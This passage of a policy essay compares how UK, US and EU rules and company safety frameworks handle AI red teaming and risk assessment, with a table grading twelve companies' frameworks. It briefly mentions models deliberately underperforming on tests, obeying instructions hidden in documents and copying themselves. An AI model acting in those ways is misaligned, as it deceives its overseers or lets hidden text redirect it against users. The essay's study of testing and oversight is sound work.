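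Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires risk assessments but leaves red teaming optional. Social media platforms and search services must assess the risks of illegal content and of content that harms children, including risks from the generative AI features that the Act covers. In its 2024 paper, Ofcom said that red teaming showed considerable promise and that it might later recommend the method in its codes of practice. It first wanted to know more about the cost and any effects on privacy and free expression. It also advised firms not to rely on red teaming alone.

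In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion profile for generative AI are voluntary. As Ziosi and colleagues describe them, organisations using the framework state why they are building a system and map its effects on individuals, communities and society. The profile emphasises testing more, and treats misuse and people's interactions with AI as important sources of risk. Together they cover much of what impact assessors and red teamers do. However, Ziosi and colleagues complain that such frameworks define the subjects of an assessment, such as fairness or well-being, too vaguely for organisations to know which to apply or how. Methods for involving the people affected are also limited or little used.

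### What companies promise to do

Many leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will find and control catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A mark of 0 per cent means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10 per cent that it barely acknowledges it, and 50 per cent that it covers it moderately well. The table gives the marks for four criteria that affect how complete a company's list of risks is.

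| Company | Covering known risks | Open-ended red teaming | Using red-team findings in risk models | Finding and adding new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
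| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The companies did much better on known risks than on unknown ones. Nine of the 12 scored nothing for open-ended red teaming. Amazon and G42 earned marks only for indicating that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA only for mentioning that it might test for "emerging risks". Only NVIDIA got any credit for feeding red-team findings into its risk models, the step-by-step accounts of how a danger could lead to harm. Meta did far better than the rest on finding and adding new risks after release, but the European Commission doesn't list it as a signatory of the EU's Code.

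These marks measure what companies have promised, which can be very different from what they do. OpenAI scored 0 per cent for open-ended red teaming, although its testers had discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. Microsoft also scored 0 per cent, even though its red team had completed more than 80 operations. Anthropic described its open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it, because a company could have stopped doing something it described years ago. That rule is fair for judging commitments, but it means that the zeros don't measure how much open-ended testing companies do.

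Grades based on frameworks can also overstate what a company does. xAI's framework commits the company to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. There are other reasons to be cautious about the grades. Stelling and colleagues work or worked for SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework. They graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The frameworks concern catastrophes, so a company could reasonably keep its work on ordinary failures, such as wrong advice about benefits, in other documents.

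The marks are still worrying, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but perhaps also a reason to promise less. A company that commits to two weeks of open-ended red teaming before every release could be fined if it stops after one week, while a company that writes only that it "may consider" such testing is much less likely to be fined, even if it never does any.

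Most of the frameworks also don't explain what they leave out. Cohere does explain that it excludes radiological and nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves because it considers research into them still immature. People can disagree with that reason, but they can see that Cohere considered these risks. When a framework doesn't mention a risk such as harmful manipulation, outsiders can't tell whether the company rejected it or overlooked it.

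### Abilities without a setting

The frameworks also focus more on a model than on how people will use it, a gap that Ziosi and colleagues criticize. According to the April 2026 review, companies examine, for example, whether a model could automate AI research or would deliberately do badly on a test. Companies pay less systematic attention to the tools and access that a product gives the model.

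Many companies decide when to act by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they must add safeguards. These thresholds are practical because a company can test whether a model has reached them before it knows who its customers will be. But they don't account for how a customer will use the model, for example by connecting it to tenants' case records. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which a model's test results may not reveal.

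The review doesn't count the frameworks with this problem and cites only a few examples. Stelling and colleagues' grading offers some support, since 9 of the 12 companies monitored only two to four areas of risk, mostly from among weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. Both analyses relied on published documents, so the companies may examine how people use their products more carefully than their frameworks suggest.

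The division of work between companies makes the gap harder to close. A model's developer can't foresee every product its customers will build, and customers often don't have access to the developer's red-teaming results. Ofcom considers it particularly important for firms to red-team their own applications when the developer hasn't shared its full results. But without those results, a customer may spend much of its time rediscovering them. The council's testers could spend three days learning that the model obeys instructions hidden in documents, which the supplier might have known for a year.

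### Requiring one method or a whole process

A law can require a particular method, such as red teaming, or a whole process for finding and managing risks. Regulators can check whether a company used a particular method. For red teaming, an inspector can ask who attacked the product, for how long and what they found. It is much harder to establish whether a company managed its risks properly, especially if the rules let the company decide what is proper. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "as appropriate" throughout the companies' frameworks, and the EU's Code is also vague in places. For instance, the number of scenarios a developer writes has only to be "appropriate".

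Developers could easily meet a rule that requires only red teaming with poor work. The term is so loose that months of work by specialists and an afternoon with a list of prompts might both count. In 2024 Ofcom found no agreed industry standards for red teaming. Some developers were wary of a detailed standard because it could lock in one approach while the field was still new. A law requiring only impact assessments would have a similar weakness. Facebook's assessment in Myanmar would presumably have met such a requirement, even though it left out the refugee crisis.

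The law can prevent a company from testing for a serious risk. Ofcom warned in its 2024 paper that making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in Britain, so a red team that got a model to produce one could face prosecution. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, suggests testing indirectly, by checking separately whether a model can produce pornography and whether it can produce pictures of children. If it can do both, it can probably combine them. A team would think of this test only if somebody had already identified the risk, by scanning past incidents or considering how people might misuse the product.

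Combining the methods covers these gaps better, but it costs more. Ofcom estimated the work involved in red teaming for a hypothetical social media company that wanted to know whether its chatbot would produce material encouraging eating disorders. The exercise would take 12 people 143 working days in total, excluding computing costs and any repairs. For a firm with five employees, each working 220 days a year, that is 13 per cent of the staff's annual working time spent looking for one kind of harm. The environmental scan and impact assessment would take additional time. Ofcom expects later exercises to be cheaper as a company gains experience, but a small firm might run out of money before that happens.

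Red teaming can be much smaller. Ofcom describes exercises in which one person examines a few harms manually. Two people working for a week would use less than 1 per cent of the small firm's working time for the year, and they could still find failures that any curious user would find on the first day. They would miss a great deal, so this would be too little testing for a product with millions of users, but it would be reasonable for a tool that helps 50 people write meeting notes.

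Under the Code, small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in the reports they send to the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute. Samwald and colleagues note that the rules may also exempt these companies from some reporting. It is better to save money on reports than on the search for risks, although the search probably costs more. The Code's recitals also encourage companies to share their testing methods and to cooperate with the businesses that build on their models, which could reduce the cost of the search.

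The best approach seems to be to require a process with a few specific steps that a regulator can check. A developer could choose its own methods for most of the work, but it would have to run at least one open-ended test on the finished product, record every finding in the inventory, and explain any entry it removed. The size of the test would depend on how many people the product could affect and how badly. Developers would also have to give their customers a summary of their red teams' findings. The council's two testers could then spend their week on the case records and the benefit rules, which the supplier has never seen.
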